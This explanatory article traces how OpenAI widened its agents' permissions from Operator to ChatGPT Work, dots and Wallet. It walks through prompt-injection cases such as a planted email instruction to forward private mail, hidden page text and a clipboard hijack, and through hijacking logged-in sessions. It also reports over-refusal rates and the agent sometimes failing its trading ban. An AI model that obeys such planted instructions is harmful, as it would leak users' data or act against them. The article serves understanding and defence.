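# How OpenAI widened what its ChatGPT agents may do, and on what evidence

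## OpenAI's agents and the ways their permissions are limited

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or calling another program, whereas a chatbot only answers. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released Operator, an agent for everyday web tasks, in January 2025, and several more agents over the next two years. Operator asked the user before most consequential steps and had the user type passwords and card numbers. As of late 2026, OpenAI's agents can work inside accounts on some websites, change things in a user's connected apps and pay with a stored card.

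A permission is a kind of action or access that the product allows the agent, along with any conditions OpenAI attaches. OpenAI widened these permissions while agents remained vulnerable to prompt injection. An agent has to read web pages and emails written by strangers, and in this attack a stranger writes text that diverts the agent from its task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) called resistance to prompt injection a "hard, open problem".

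### How an agent acts

A browser agent works in a loop. Software takes a screenshot of the browser window and passes it to the model along with the user's request. The model reasons about what the screenshot shows and outputs an action, such as a click at a certain point or a string of keystrokes. The software performs the action, the page changes, and the software takes a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model judges the task finished or something makes it stop and turn to the user. Some agents receive the text of the page instead of a screenshot, but the loop is the same.

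OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the product, describes how Operator was trained in two stages. Supervised learning on examples taught the model to read a screen and place the cursor. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, then taught it to reason, correct its errors and cope with surprises. The trained model relied heavily on the screen image. When Operator had to copy text such as a Bitcoin wallet address, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and it made mistakes.

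An agent can also use an outside service, such as a mailbox or a file store, without going through a web page. It does this through a connector, which OpenAI now usually calls an app or a plugin. The connector gives the model a set of named operations, such as "search messages" or "send message". The model names an operation and fills in the details, and the service sends back data.

Actions taken through a connector are easier to police than clicks on a screen. A request to send an email through a connector is labelled as such, so an ordinary program can hold it, check the recipient and wait for approval. A click has no label, so something, usually a model, has to interpret the page to determine that the click will send an email.

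Since 31 August 2026, the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app has been able to call tools that a website provides, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). The website also supplies the labels for these tools. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that such tools bring new risks of prompt injection and of exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it.

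### The products, 2025 to 2026

| Launch | Product | What it is | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | Agent with a remote browser | Gone; OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Operator's browser plus research tools, a terminal and connectors | Gone; OpenAI directs users to ChatGPT Work |
| 29 September 2025 | Instant Checkout | A "Buy" button inside a chat | OpenAI had moved away from it by March 2026 |
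| October 2025 | Atlas | A web browser with an agent built in | Gone; OpenAI set its end for 9 August 2026 |
| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Agent for long tasks across apps, files and websites | Current |
| 29 September 2026 | dots | Always-on personal agents, each with its own computer | Current |
| 13 November 2026 | ChatGPT Wallet | A stored card with which dots can pay | Current, for some US subscribers |

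The agents' names changed more than their functions did. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, lists July 2025 as the release date of ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* says the company merged Operator with deep research, its tool for long research questions, because Operator could not write detailed reports and deep research could not reach pages behind a login. ChatGPT agent is no longer available either, according to its old help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

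OpenAI announced the end of Atlas nine months after launching it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) treats the closure as a reshuffle rather than a retreat. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* supports that reading, since it directs users to a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and to an extension for Chrome. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), also has a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer and keeps running after the user leaves.

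With Instant Checkout, the user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the details, and ChatGPT passed the order to the merchant's own systems. Unlike with the other products, no agent clicked through a shop's website. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) says Instant Checkout "struggled", and Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI quickly moved away from it. Dots, by contrast, were still reaching new customers at the end of the year. In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) described setting one up for a small business in the first days of December.

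### Prompt injection

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails, and one of them is a newsletter from a sender the user does not know. At the bottom is an instruction for any assistant handling the mailbox to forward the latest message from the user's dentist to a certain address. An agent that works properly treats the instruction as part of the newsletter, and may mention it in the summary as something strange. If the agent forwards the dentist's message, the prompt injection has succeeded. The sender needed only the user's email address, not a password or access to the user's computer.

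The attack is possible because the user's request and the newsletter both reach the model as input, and the model has to determine which to follow. In the system card, OpenAI similarly defines the attack as one in which a model "mistakenly follows untrusted instructions appearing somewhere in its input".

The card describes a real test of the same kind, in which testers had Operator check a mailbox containing an email that addressed it by name and told it to open a link and fill in a survey. Operator stopped and asked whether it should go ahead, and OpenAI presents this as an averted attack. But Operator's question described the survey as something the user had requested. The email had deceived the agent, so the pause would help only a user who noticed the mistake.

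### The kinds of limit

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by who is at fault. The user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a mistake, or the website may be hostile. Several of the limits that OpenAI has used ever since were first meant mainly to prevent harm from the model's mistakes. The company called them "speed bumps" for a deliberate attacker.

The strictest limit is the proactive refusal, where the agent declines a whole category of task because a mistake would do too much harm, even if the task is legal and the user wants it done. For example, Operator would not buy or sell shares. A confirmation is less strict. The agent prepares the action, describes it and waits for the user to approve it. OpenAI chose which actions need confirmation based on how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to reverse, so the agent asks before sending an email but not before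 opening a search page.

In a takeover, the user controls the agent's browser directly. When ChatGPT agent reached a login page, it paused and handed control to the user. OpenAI took no screenshots while the user typed, so the password never reached the model. The browser stayed logged in afterwards because it ran remotely and kept its cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a returning visitor. Takeover therefore protected the password but not the account, which the agent then used while logged in.

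Watch mode covers sites where a mistake would be serious, such as email. On these sites, the agent runs only while the user keeps the page open and stays active. Site blocks keep the agent off some websites altogether. OpenAI's blocklist for ChatGPT agent applied to both its browser and its connectors, and companies could ask OpenAI to add sites. Logged-out mode, a feature of Atlas, let the agent browse without using the accounts the user was signed in to.

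OpenAI also limits who gets a product. It released Operator to a small group first so that it could watch real use closely before a wider release. ChatGPT agent was available only to paying customers, with 40 requests a month on the cheaper Plus plan, and it stayed off in large organisations until an administrator switched it on. Wallet began with adults in the United States on the Pro plan. Limiting access reduces the number of people exposed while OpenAI learns what goes wrong, but it doesn't protect those who have the product.

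### Limits in the model and limits outside it

Some of these limits exist only as trained behaviour. Operator asked before sending an email only because it had been trained to, and on a set of 607 test tasks it asked in 92% of the cases that called for a confirmation. Its proactive refusals also depended on training alone. Limits of this kind are vulnerable to prompt injection, since text that can make a model forward an email may also make it act as if the user had already agreed.

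Other limits are enforced by software that the model cannot bypass. A logged-out browser holds no login, so websites treat the agent as an anonymous visitor whatever it tries. For companies that build their own agents in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* describes "Connector Action Constraints", rules about what an agent may ask a connector to do. One rule allows emails only to recipients at a given domain. That rule would keep the dentist's message in the example above from reaching an outside address, even if the newsletter had completely fooled the model. The constraints do not filter what a connector sends back, so the newsletter's hidden line would still reach the agent and could mislead it in ways the rule does not cover.

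In many of OpenAI's safeguards, software outside the agent stops the action, but a second model decides when. Operator had a monitor that watched the screen for suspected injections and paused the task. The cloud browser has a setting under which ChatGPT reviews a web address and interrupts the user only if the address looks unsafe. For dots, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before the agent acts. Attacking two models is harder than attacking one, but the protection is still probabilistic. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2025, writing that many of its layers "rely on machine learning models" and that making such models robust to attack was an unsolved research problem.

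A confirmation can be a limit inside the model or outside it. It is inside if the model decides whether to ask the user, and outside if software holds every payment until it has a fingerprint, because no text on a web page can supply the fingerprint. Even then, the software establishes only that the user approved the purchase, not that they read the details first.

Some injections don't require the agent to do anything that software limits would block. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for help finding an apartment, and text planted in one listing leads the agent to recommend that listing over better ones. The agent was allowed both to read the public page and to write the answer.

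### Four ways to widen a permission

OpenAI can give its agents more room in four ways, and each changes the risk differently.

OpenAI can widen an agent's permissions by adding new kinds of action. It gave ChatGPT agent a terminal for running code, which Operator lacked, and Wallet later let dots make payments. A new kind of action increases the damage a single error or attack can do.

OpenAI can give the agent access to more accounts. The cloud browser is the clearest example, because OpenAI changed its access within weeks. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser handled only public pages, and a task stopped if a site required a login or a payment. From 25 August, OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers sign in to some sites and have the agent continue inside the account, still with confirmations before consequential actions. A signed-in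 agent can see and lose things that an agent limited to public pages cannot reach.

Widening an agent's permissions can also mean letting it act without pausing for approval. According to the later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks by default before it visits a new website. Users can instead have ChatGPT do the checking or allow every site, though OpenAI advises against the latter. For connected apps, company administrators can choose automatic approval of actions that OpenAI classes as low-risk. These settings don't let the agent do anything new, but they remove a chance for a person to catch a mistake.

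Finally, OpenAI can admit more users. Even if the agent stays the same, more copies of it will then read any text that an attacker plants on a popular page, so the attacker has more to gain by planting it.

ChatGPT Wallet extended what dots may do by letting them pay for purchases, but it launched with limits. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase and says the agent does not receive the real card number. The first release also went to a narrow group. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI's goal is to give agents more control over purchases in time. It could do so just by removing pauses, without changing the agent, the card or the shops.

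## From Operator to ChatGPT agent: the launch limits and what became of them

OpenAI's test for confirmations was how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to reverse. The test came from a wider policy behind Operator's rules, under which OpenAI graded both tasks, the goals a user sets, and actions, the steps the agent takes towards them. The grades reflected harm to other people as well as to the user, and they determined whether Operator could go ahead, needed the user's approval or supervision, or had to refuse. OpenAI published this principle with a handful of examples, but not the grades.

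### Buying a pair of shoes

One of OpenAI's examples is a user who asks Operator to buy new shoes. Operator has to search for shoes, go to the shop's checkout page and complete the purchase. A bad search does almost no harm, since the user can ignore the results, and opening the checkout page doesn't commit the user to anything. But if Operator buys the wrong pair, the user has paid for it and has to send it back. OpenAI expected this to inconvenience and frustrate the user, which was enough to require a safeguard but not to make Operator refuse the task.

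The working version of the policy is in Operator's system prompt, the instructions that OpenAI gives the model before the user types anything. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy within days of the launch. Willison (2025) published extracts in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* and called them better documentation than OpenAI's official pages. OpenAI told Operator to ask for confirmation "before the final step of any task with external side effects". The prompt's examples include making purchases, sending messages, deleting or editing data, booking appointments and moving files. OpenAI also told Operator not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart.

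With the shoes, then, Operator would search, choose a pair, fill the cart and go to the checkout without consulting the user. There it would hand over the browser so the user could type the card number. It would then take the browser back, describe the order, wait for approval and place the order itself.

So OpenAI's agents could already complete purchases in January 2025. A fuller copy of the prompt, *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, describes Operator as helping with online tasks, "even purchases and tasks involving sensitive information". But Operator could not pay unless the user typed in the card details.

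The rule about intermediate steps has a weakness, because an intermediate step can itself do harm. If an agent types the user's home address into a form on the wrong website, the site may record the address before anyone presses "submit". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published six months later, lists a similar risk, that the agent might type personal information into an online form when the user didn't expect to share it.

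### Operator's other launch rules

Takeover applied to passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Willison was amused that OpenAI kept Operator from solving CAPTCHAs simply by telling it not to.

Watch mode applied to email and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), to financial services. Operator also refused banking transactions. Together, these rules suggest that a user could have Operator look something up on a bank's website under supervision, but not move money there.

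Besides banking transactions, Operator refused to trade shares or make high-stakes decisions, such as those on job applications. *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), OpenAI's post about the model behind Operator, says these refusals of higher-risk tasks apply "for now". The system prompt separately lists subjects to refuse, including alcohol, weapons, gambling and song lyrics. Willison guessed that OpenAI included lyrics to avoid a fight with the music industry. That list has little to do with how bad a mistake would be, so the grading policy does not explain every refusal.

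OpenAI also blocked some websites outright, including many gambling sites, adult entertainment sites, and shops selling drugs or guns. It enforced these blocks outside the model, so they did not depend on Operator's judgment.

At launch, OpenAI offered Operator only to adults in the United States on the Pro plan, which cost $200 a month. It planned to extend Operator to cheaper plans and to organisations "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale", but expanded to more countries first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025), Pro users in countries including Australia, Brazil, India and the United Kingdom had access by 21 February 2025, and users in the EU by 13 March.

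Between those dates, OpenAI also released the underlying model to selected developers to build their own agents. It warned that developers could change the model's system messages, which made the rules easier to get around. It also warned that a prompt injection could do more harm on a developer's own computer than in Operator's remote browser. It recommended that developers isolate the agent and review its actions.

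The confirmations drew complaints immediately. Futurism objected that users could not walk away from the computer if Operator needed their approval for every important step, which undercut the idea of an agent acting on their behalf. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July, it wrote that it would keep adjusting how much oversight users had to provide, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe.

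### May 2025: a new model under the same rules

On 23 May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a newer model trained to reason at length. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) described the same safeguards as before: confirmations, watch mode, refusals and a monitor that checked the screen for prompt injections. OpenAI left the monitor unchanged and gave the new model extra training on when to confirm and when to refuse. It announced no new limits and lifted none.

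OpenAI also gave o3 Operator no terminal or other place to run code, even though the new model, o3, could write it.

With the new model, the rate at which harmless requests were refused in OpenAI's tests fell from 30% to 13%. In January, OpenAI had deliberately made Operator cautious, accepting that it would refuse some tasks it should have done. For users whose ordinary requests had been refused, the model update had much the same effect as a wider permission, even though the written rules stayed the same.

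### July 2025: more tools, more users and some new restrictions

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, kept Operator's main safeguards but could also run code in a terminal, read from connected services and repeat a finished task on a schedule. OpenAI opened it to Plus and Team subscribers as well as Pro, and added the Enterprise and Edu plans on 8 August.

OpenAI acknowledged that the agent's wider tools and larger audience meant "its overall risk profile is higher", even with stronger safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with its January plan to expand access once it was confident in Operator's safety. OpenAI released test results with the new agent but set no pass mark for resistance to prompt injection, so outsiders could not check whether the agent had met that condition.

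The new tools came with limits that Operator had not needed. OpenAI turned off memory, ChatGPT's record of what it learned about the user in earlier conversations. A prompt injection might otherwise have led the agent to send those details to an attacker.

OpenAI also limited the terminal's internet access to GET requests, which fetch something from a server, and allowed these only for downloading images or certain datasets, such as official government data. A GET request can still leak information because its address may contain any text, so an agent could request a page whose address included the user's private data. Restricting what the terminal could fetch made such leaks harder.

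The browser had no such restriction. According to a copy of ChatGPT agent's system prompt, which a user named Rutledge posted and OpenAI has not confirmed, the agent should get other kinds of file by opening the address in the browser, right-clicking and saving the file. The agent could then work on the file in the terminal. The limit therefore closed one route to the internet but left the browser, which was more closely watched.

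At launch, connectors gave the agent read-only access, so it could summarise an inbox or find a free slot in a calendar. According to OpenAI, the user had to take over the browser and log in to the site before the agent could send an email or book the slot. Any change the agent made in a connected account therefore went through the browser, where confirmations and watch mode applied.

Watch mode became stricter in one respect. Once ChatGPT agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. An agent that read a mailbox and then went to an unfamiliar website would still stop if the user left the conversation.

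In the prompt that Rutledge posted, OpenAI also asks the agent to be more careful with personal data and on-screen text. If the agent is unsure about sharing information, such as details from an earlier task, it should ask the user. If it notices a possible prompt injection, it should stop and tell the user immediately rather than wait for the final step. Operator's prompt already required the agent to get confirmation before following instructions from a website or email, so the newer wording mainly makes the response more urgent.

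For ordinary work, however, the same prompt tells the agent to "go as far as you can without checking in with the user". If a detail is missing, the agent should make a sensible assumption, mention it and carry on, unless the task is impossible without that detail. The final confirmation remained, but the user could expect fewer questions before it.

### The rules side by side

The table shows each rule from Operator through the newest products for which OpenAI has described it. "None stated" means OpenAI gave no reason in its launch documents or help pages.

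| Rule | Operator, January 2025 | o3 Operator, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Latest known state, late 2026 | Reason OpenAI stated for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of final steps | Before any final step with outside effects | No change | Kept; also at once on a suspected injection | Cloud browser asks before actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment | None stated |
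| Intermediate steps | No confirmation | No change stated | No confirmation, unless unsure about sharing personal data | Cloud browser also asks before visiting a new site, by default | None stated |
| Passwords and card numbers | User types them during takeover | No change stated | Kept | User types passwords into a secure form; dots can pay with a stored card | Form: none stated. Stored card: user need not re-enter details |
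| Watch mode | Email and financial sites | High-risk sites such as email | Email, banking and similar; stays on for the rest of the task | Cloud browser keeps working after the user leaves | None stated |
| Bank transfers and share trading | Refuses | No change stated | Refuses | No lifting announced | No change |
| High-stakes decisions | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses if based on sensitive personal data | No newer rule stated | None stated |
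| Blocked sites | Many gambling, adult, drug and gun sites | No change stated | Blocklist covers browser and connectors | Cloud browser users can also allow or block single sites | Security, safety and compliance, for the blocklist; none for the user setting |
| Who has access | Pro, United States | Pro, more countries | Pro, Plus and Team; Enterprise and Edu in August | Cloud browser: paid plans except Go, in supported regions | Start small and learn, then expand once confident |
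| Terminal | None | None | Yes, with limited downloads | ChatGPT Work: administrators can set network access | Download limits: prompt injection. Later change: none stated |
| Connectors | None | None | Read only | Read and write | Reading: to find relevant information. Writing: to carry out work in the user's apps |
| Memory | No rule stated | No rule stated | Off at launch | Dots have memory | Off: to prevent theft of remembered data. On: none stated |

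### What OpenAI relaxed

OpenAI narrowed one refusal as early as July 2025. Operator had declined high-stakes decisions in general. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described only a refusal to base such decisions on highly sensitive personal data. Under the prompt that Rutledge posted, the agent must refuse if a high-impact decision affects someone other than the user and also rests on information from a list that includes race, health and employment performance reports, but it may help otherwise. An employer could therefore have the agent choose between applicants by their years of experience, which Operator's broader rule seems to have excluded.

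OpenAI kept part of the old limit as a rule for users. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits them from automating decisions about employment, credit or housing without human involvement. The rule works only if users follow it or OpenAI catches those who don't, whereas a refusal by the agent stops the task before it starts.

Watch mode lasted as long as ChatGPT agent did. OpenAI wrote at launch that it might revisit the rule as other safeguards improved and it learned from real use, but the agent's help page still listed watch mode when OpenAI withdrew the product in 2026. The cloud browser, which took over the agent's web tasks, does not require the user to stay. According to OpenAI, it pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI's example tasks include comparing plans inside a utility account and updating records in accounting software.

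Watch mode could detect whether the user was active and had the page open, but not whether they were following what the agent did. Still, it gave the user a chance to notice a mistake that the agent had not recognised as risky. Confirmations can't do this, because the agent asks for one only when it recognises that it is about to do something important. OpenAI has not published evidence that its other safeguards make up for the loss of watch mode.

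OpenAI may also have narrowed the confirmation rule. The cloud browser asks before actions that could be hard to reverse, or that create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. Operator's system prompt required confirmation before any final step with outside effects, including moving a file or editing data, and many such changes are easy to undo. The comparison is uncertain because the cloud browser's rule comes from a short help page, while Operator's comes from the model's actual instructions. OpenAI also described Operator's rule more loosely in public than in the prompt, promising in January 2025 that it would ask for confirmation before "any significant action".

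Newer products also give users more say over when the agent pauses. In Operator, OpenAI had made most of these choices for everyone. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work users decide when the agent needs their approval, and that "auto-review" uses one of OpenAI's models to check important actions in connected tools before they happen. When OpenAI introduced dots, it invited users to define what their agent could do on its own.

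In July 2026, when OpenAI still limited the cloud browser to public pages, the browser could do less than Operator had eighteen months earlier. Operator's users could log in, type a card number and let the agent place an order. Notebookcheck reported in August that OpenAI had added sign-in shortly after the company's documentation had ruled it out. If so, OpenAI was restoring a permission that its earlier agents had, under different conditions.

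### What stayed the same while the agent gained reach

ChatGPT agent kept most of Operator's rules, but they covered a smaller share of what could go wrong. The clearest example is the confirmation rule, which required both agents to ask before sending an email. But ChatGPT agent could read a mailbox through a connector, open a stranger's website in the browser and run code, all within one task. Asking before the final step did not limit what the agent read beforehand or how that material affected what it did next. OpenAI cited this combination of tools as one reason a prompt injection could do more harm than in earlier products.

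OpenAI similarly kept its rule on passwords. For logins in the cloud browser, it replaced ordinary takeover with a sign-in form. The form still keeps the password from the model, and a second model first checks the request for signs of phishing. As with takeover, the agent can keep using the account after the user signs in, so signing in for a small task may also give it access for a larger one.

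OpenAI also kept the ban on bank transfers and share trading, though its reasons are not entirely clear. In Operator's system card, the ban follows from the grading policy, since sending a large sum to the wrong person is a severe mistake. The prompt that Rutledge posted allows ChatGPT agent to complete everyday purchases but bars it, "for legal reasons", from making transfers, opening bank accounts or trading shares. If the main worry is mistakes, OpenAI could lift the ban once its agents become reliable enough, but a legal obstacle would remain however well they performed.

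OpenAI kept its written ban on high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers, but ChatGPT agent broke it more often than the earlier o3 Operator. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT agent refused these tasks 89% of the time, compared with 98% for o3 Operator.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has given ChatGPT access to more of its users' financial information. By October 2026, OpenAI was extending a feature called Finances to free users in the United States, who can connect their financial accounts and ask about their spending and investments. OpenAI describes the feature as a source of advice and does not offer to move users' money.

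## Logins: the Atlas browser's two modes, and agents that sign in by themselves

Operator's remote browser started signed out of every account and could reach only those the user signed in to during a takeover. With Atlas, which OpenAI released for the Mac on 21 October 2025, the agent worked in the user's everyday browser. OpenAI invited new users to import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). Free users could also use Atlas, but only Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got agent mode, which OpenAI labelled a preview.

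### What a login leaves behind

When someone logs in to a website, the site checks the password, and perhaps a code from the user's phone, then gives the browser a cookie containing a long string of characters. The browser sends this string with every later request, and the site treats whoever sends it as that user until the session expires or the user logs out. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, points out that even the strongest login produces such a string, and that anyone who holds it "becomes me".

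An agent in a signed-in browser doesn't need to see the password or the cookie. When it clicks, the browser attaches the cookie, and the site receives a request from the user's account. The request may carry no sign that it came from an AI browser. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) found that Atlas sent websites the same identifying text as Google Chrome on a Mac.

If a prompt injection succeeds, the attacker can use all these sessions. According to Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT’s Atlas Browser*, a hijacked Atlas could send emails, post on social media and open files in Google Drive in the user's name, among other things. Zenity Labs is the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents. Srini Devadas, a computer scientist at MIT, made the same point to Fortune, saying that if attackers can trick the assistant, "it is as if you were tricked" (Nolan,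 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*).

An attack can start on one site and do harm on another. If a user asks the agent to compare hotels while a mailbox is open in the same browser, a planted hotel review could direct the agent to the mailbox. Browsers normally stop the code on one website from reading the pages of another, but the agent reads both pages and can carry text between them. Zenity Labs adds that a browser can send requests to any address on the internet, so a hijacked agent has a way to send the data out.

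The agent can do whatever the user can, with some exceptions. Some sites require the password again before an important change, and OpenAI barred Atlas's agent from using saved passwords. OpenAI also trained the agent to ask the user before many important actions. These safeguards don't protect information the agent only has to read, such as old emails.

Tying a login session to one device would not solve the problem either. Helme's company, Report URI, has offered its users such sessions since September 2026, and they make a stolen cookie useless on any other device. But a hijacked agent doesn't need to steal the cookie, because it is already acting from the user's own browser on that device.

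### Logged-in and logged-out mode

Atlas users could turn on agent mode themselves, or agree when ChatGPT asked to start opening tabs and clicking. They could then run the agent logged in or logged out.

In logged-in mode, the agent could use any account the user was signed in to in the browser. In logged-out mode, it started without the browser's existing cookies, so a visit to Gmail led only to the login page. According to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent could sign in to an account in this mode only with the user's specific approval.

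Zenity Labs found that the mode a user chose first became the default for later tasks. Someone who chose logged-in mode to order groceries would therefore probably later research a holiday in the same mode, with every account open, although the research needed none of them.

Logged-out mode kept the agent out of the user's email, stored files and other accounts, which is why OpenAI recommended it for holiday research. It did not stop prompt injection. A planted listing could still distort a recommendation, and the agent could still pass on anything the user had written in the request.

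Users who needed the agent to use one account had fewer good options. They could hide individual sites from ChatGPT with a switch in the address bar. From December 2025 they could also create several profiles, each with its own cookies, so they could have given the agent a profile signed in only to, say, a supermarket. But OpenAI presented profiles as a way to separate work, school and personal browsing, so users would have had to think of this use themselves.

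The day after the launch, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published advice on the two modes. Willison (2025) reproduces most of it in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey recommended logged-out mode for any task that did not require acting inside an account. He considered logged-in mode most appropriate for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites", where he thought the risk of prompt injection was lower. He gave adding ingredients to a shopping cart as an example of a fairly safe request, and asking the agent to review the user's emails and take whatever actions were needed as an example of a riskier one.

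A narrow request helps because it makes a planted instruction easier to recognise. Forwarding an email is clearly not part of buying flour and eggs, but it might be part of dealing with the morning's emails. A trusted site helps if few strangers can write on it. A reputable company's site may not meet that condition, since Gmail delivers messages from anyone.

Stuckey's advice limits the agent's task but not its access. An agent buying flour in logged-in mode can still open the user's mailbox, and only its training and OpenAI's other safeguards keep it from doing so.

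OpenAI itself later promoted a use that fits the advice poorly. In February 2026, it announced that Atlas's agent had become more persistent at tedious work, such as going through hundreds of emails to extract action items. To do this, the agent has to be logged in to the mailbox and read hundreds of messages that other people wrote, although listing action items is safer than acting on them.

### Whether users can judge the risk

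Willison called logged-out mode "very smart" and said he already used a similar arrangement with coding agents. He objected to logged-in mode because OpenAI was delegating security decisions to its users, which he considered an unfair burden on almost anyone. Zenity Labs welcomed the requirement that users turn the agent on themselves, but objected that most of them don't know the risks, and cited thirty years of experience as a reason not to trust users with security decisions.

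George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that importing passwords and browsing history from Chrome is so easy that users don't realise what they are sharing and are "not really opting in knowingly".

These critics argue from long experience with other software, and none of them measured what Atlas users understood. But an Atlas release note from 4 February 2026 gives them some support. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had improved switching between chat and agent mode, so fewer users should get stuck "accidentally sending chat messages into agent mode". OpenAI didn't say how many users had done this, but users who hadn't noticed that the agent was on are unlikely to have considered which accounts it could reach.

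When Nolan asked OpenAI for comment, the company pointed to Stuckey's post. It answered more fully in November, when it listed its defences against prompt injection. Under the heading "Let users decide", OpenAI wrote that it explains the risks of certain features so that users can make informed decisions. User choice was only one layer of defence, alongside training, monitors and confirmations. OpenAI also advised users to give the agent specific instructions, but acknowledged that this makes attacks harder, not impossible.

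Stuckey compared the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when people had to learn what responsible use meant. Willison replied that the average user never really learned to avoid viruses. He argued that phones have done much better because they tightly restrict what software can do. If he is right, OpenAI should rely less on educating users and more on limits it sets itself.

OpenAI's reply works better for some decisions than for others. Most people can tell whether a task, such as looking up a shop's opening hours or paying its bill, needs one of their accounts. But they can't tell whether a page contains planted instructions, which an attacker may have written in white text on a white background. OpenAI could have made every new task start logged out and asked for access only when the task required an account. Users would then have had to answer the easier question, though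 with some extra clicks.

### Atlas's other limits

OpenAI placed several other limits on the agent at launch, most of which applied in both modes. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. It could not access other apps or the computer's files. It also could not read or write ChatGPT's memories, or use saved passwords or autofill. The pages it visited did not appear in the user's browsing history.

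OpenAI also kept watch mode for sensitive sites, such as bank sites. Willison tried it on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on an online banking site. The agent kept going on both after he switched to another application. Two sites are a small test, and OpenAI had not published a list of the sites it considered sensitive, but watch mode evidently did not cover every bank.

OpenAI tightened one rule within a week. Early users had shown that a web page could get the agent to press a button that replaced the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link, which the user might later paste. On 28 October, OpenAI gave the agent a separate clipboard but did not say why.

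At launch, Atlas users could import their passwords but still had to log in to each site once. In January 2026, OpenAI also let them import cookies from Chrome, so a new user could be logged in to their accounts from the start. When OpenAI closed Atlas in August, it warned users not to share exported cookie files unless they trusted the recipient and understood what access the files might give.

Some of Atlas's limits no longer apply, because OpenAI set different rules for the products that replaced it. One of these products, the Chrome extension, began as a tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* documents that earlier version, and Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) describes the version for ChatGPT. The table compares Atlas's limits with the rules for the later products.

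| Atlas's agent at launch | Later products |
|---|---|
| Could not download files | The Chrome extension can |
| Could not reach files on the computer | The Codex version can upload them if the user turns this on in Chrome |
| Could not use ChatGPT's memories | The Codex version can use Codex's saved memories if the user has that feature on |
| Could not use saved passwords | Dots can sign in with them once the user approves |
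| Could not run code in the browser or install extensions | No lifting announced |
| Paused on some financial sites unless the user watched | No such pause in the documentation for the Codex version |
| Could run logged out | No such mode in that documentation; OpenAI recommends the app's own browser for public pages |

The desktop app's browser partly replaces logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that this browser keeps its own cookies and does not use the user's Chrome profile, so it starts without the user's everyday logins. The user can still sign in to sites there. If a task could use a session already open in Chrome, ChatGPT may suggest switching to the extension. Switching saves the user a login and gives the agent access to the browser where the user's other accounts are open.

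### The Chrome extension

The extension let the agent work in the user's own logged-in browser, as it could in Atlas, without requiring the user to change browsers. *Codex for Chrome*, a guide from May 2026, when the tool was still for Codex, warned that the extension worked with the user's full Chrome identity, including cookies and the saved passwords that Chrome fills in automatically. If the guide is right, an expired session might not stop the agent, because Chrome could fill in the login form and leave only a button to press. Atlas had explicitly barred its agent from using autofilled passwords.

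On 15 October 2026, OpenAI announced that the extension could also act for ChatGPT users. In Chat mode, ChatGPT reads the open tabs and answers questions about them. In Work mode, it can fill in forms, send messages and download files, using the accounts already open. According to Digital Matters, the extension had seven million users four days after the announcement, and it also runs in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi.

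Under Operator's rule, the user typed each password during a task and knew that the agent would use the account. Extension users may have typed the password months earlier for their own purposes, and they don't type it again for the agent. Signing in to an account is therefore no longer also a decision to give the agent access.

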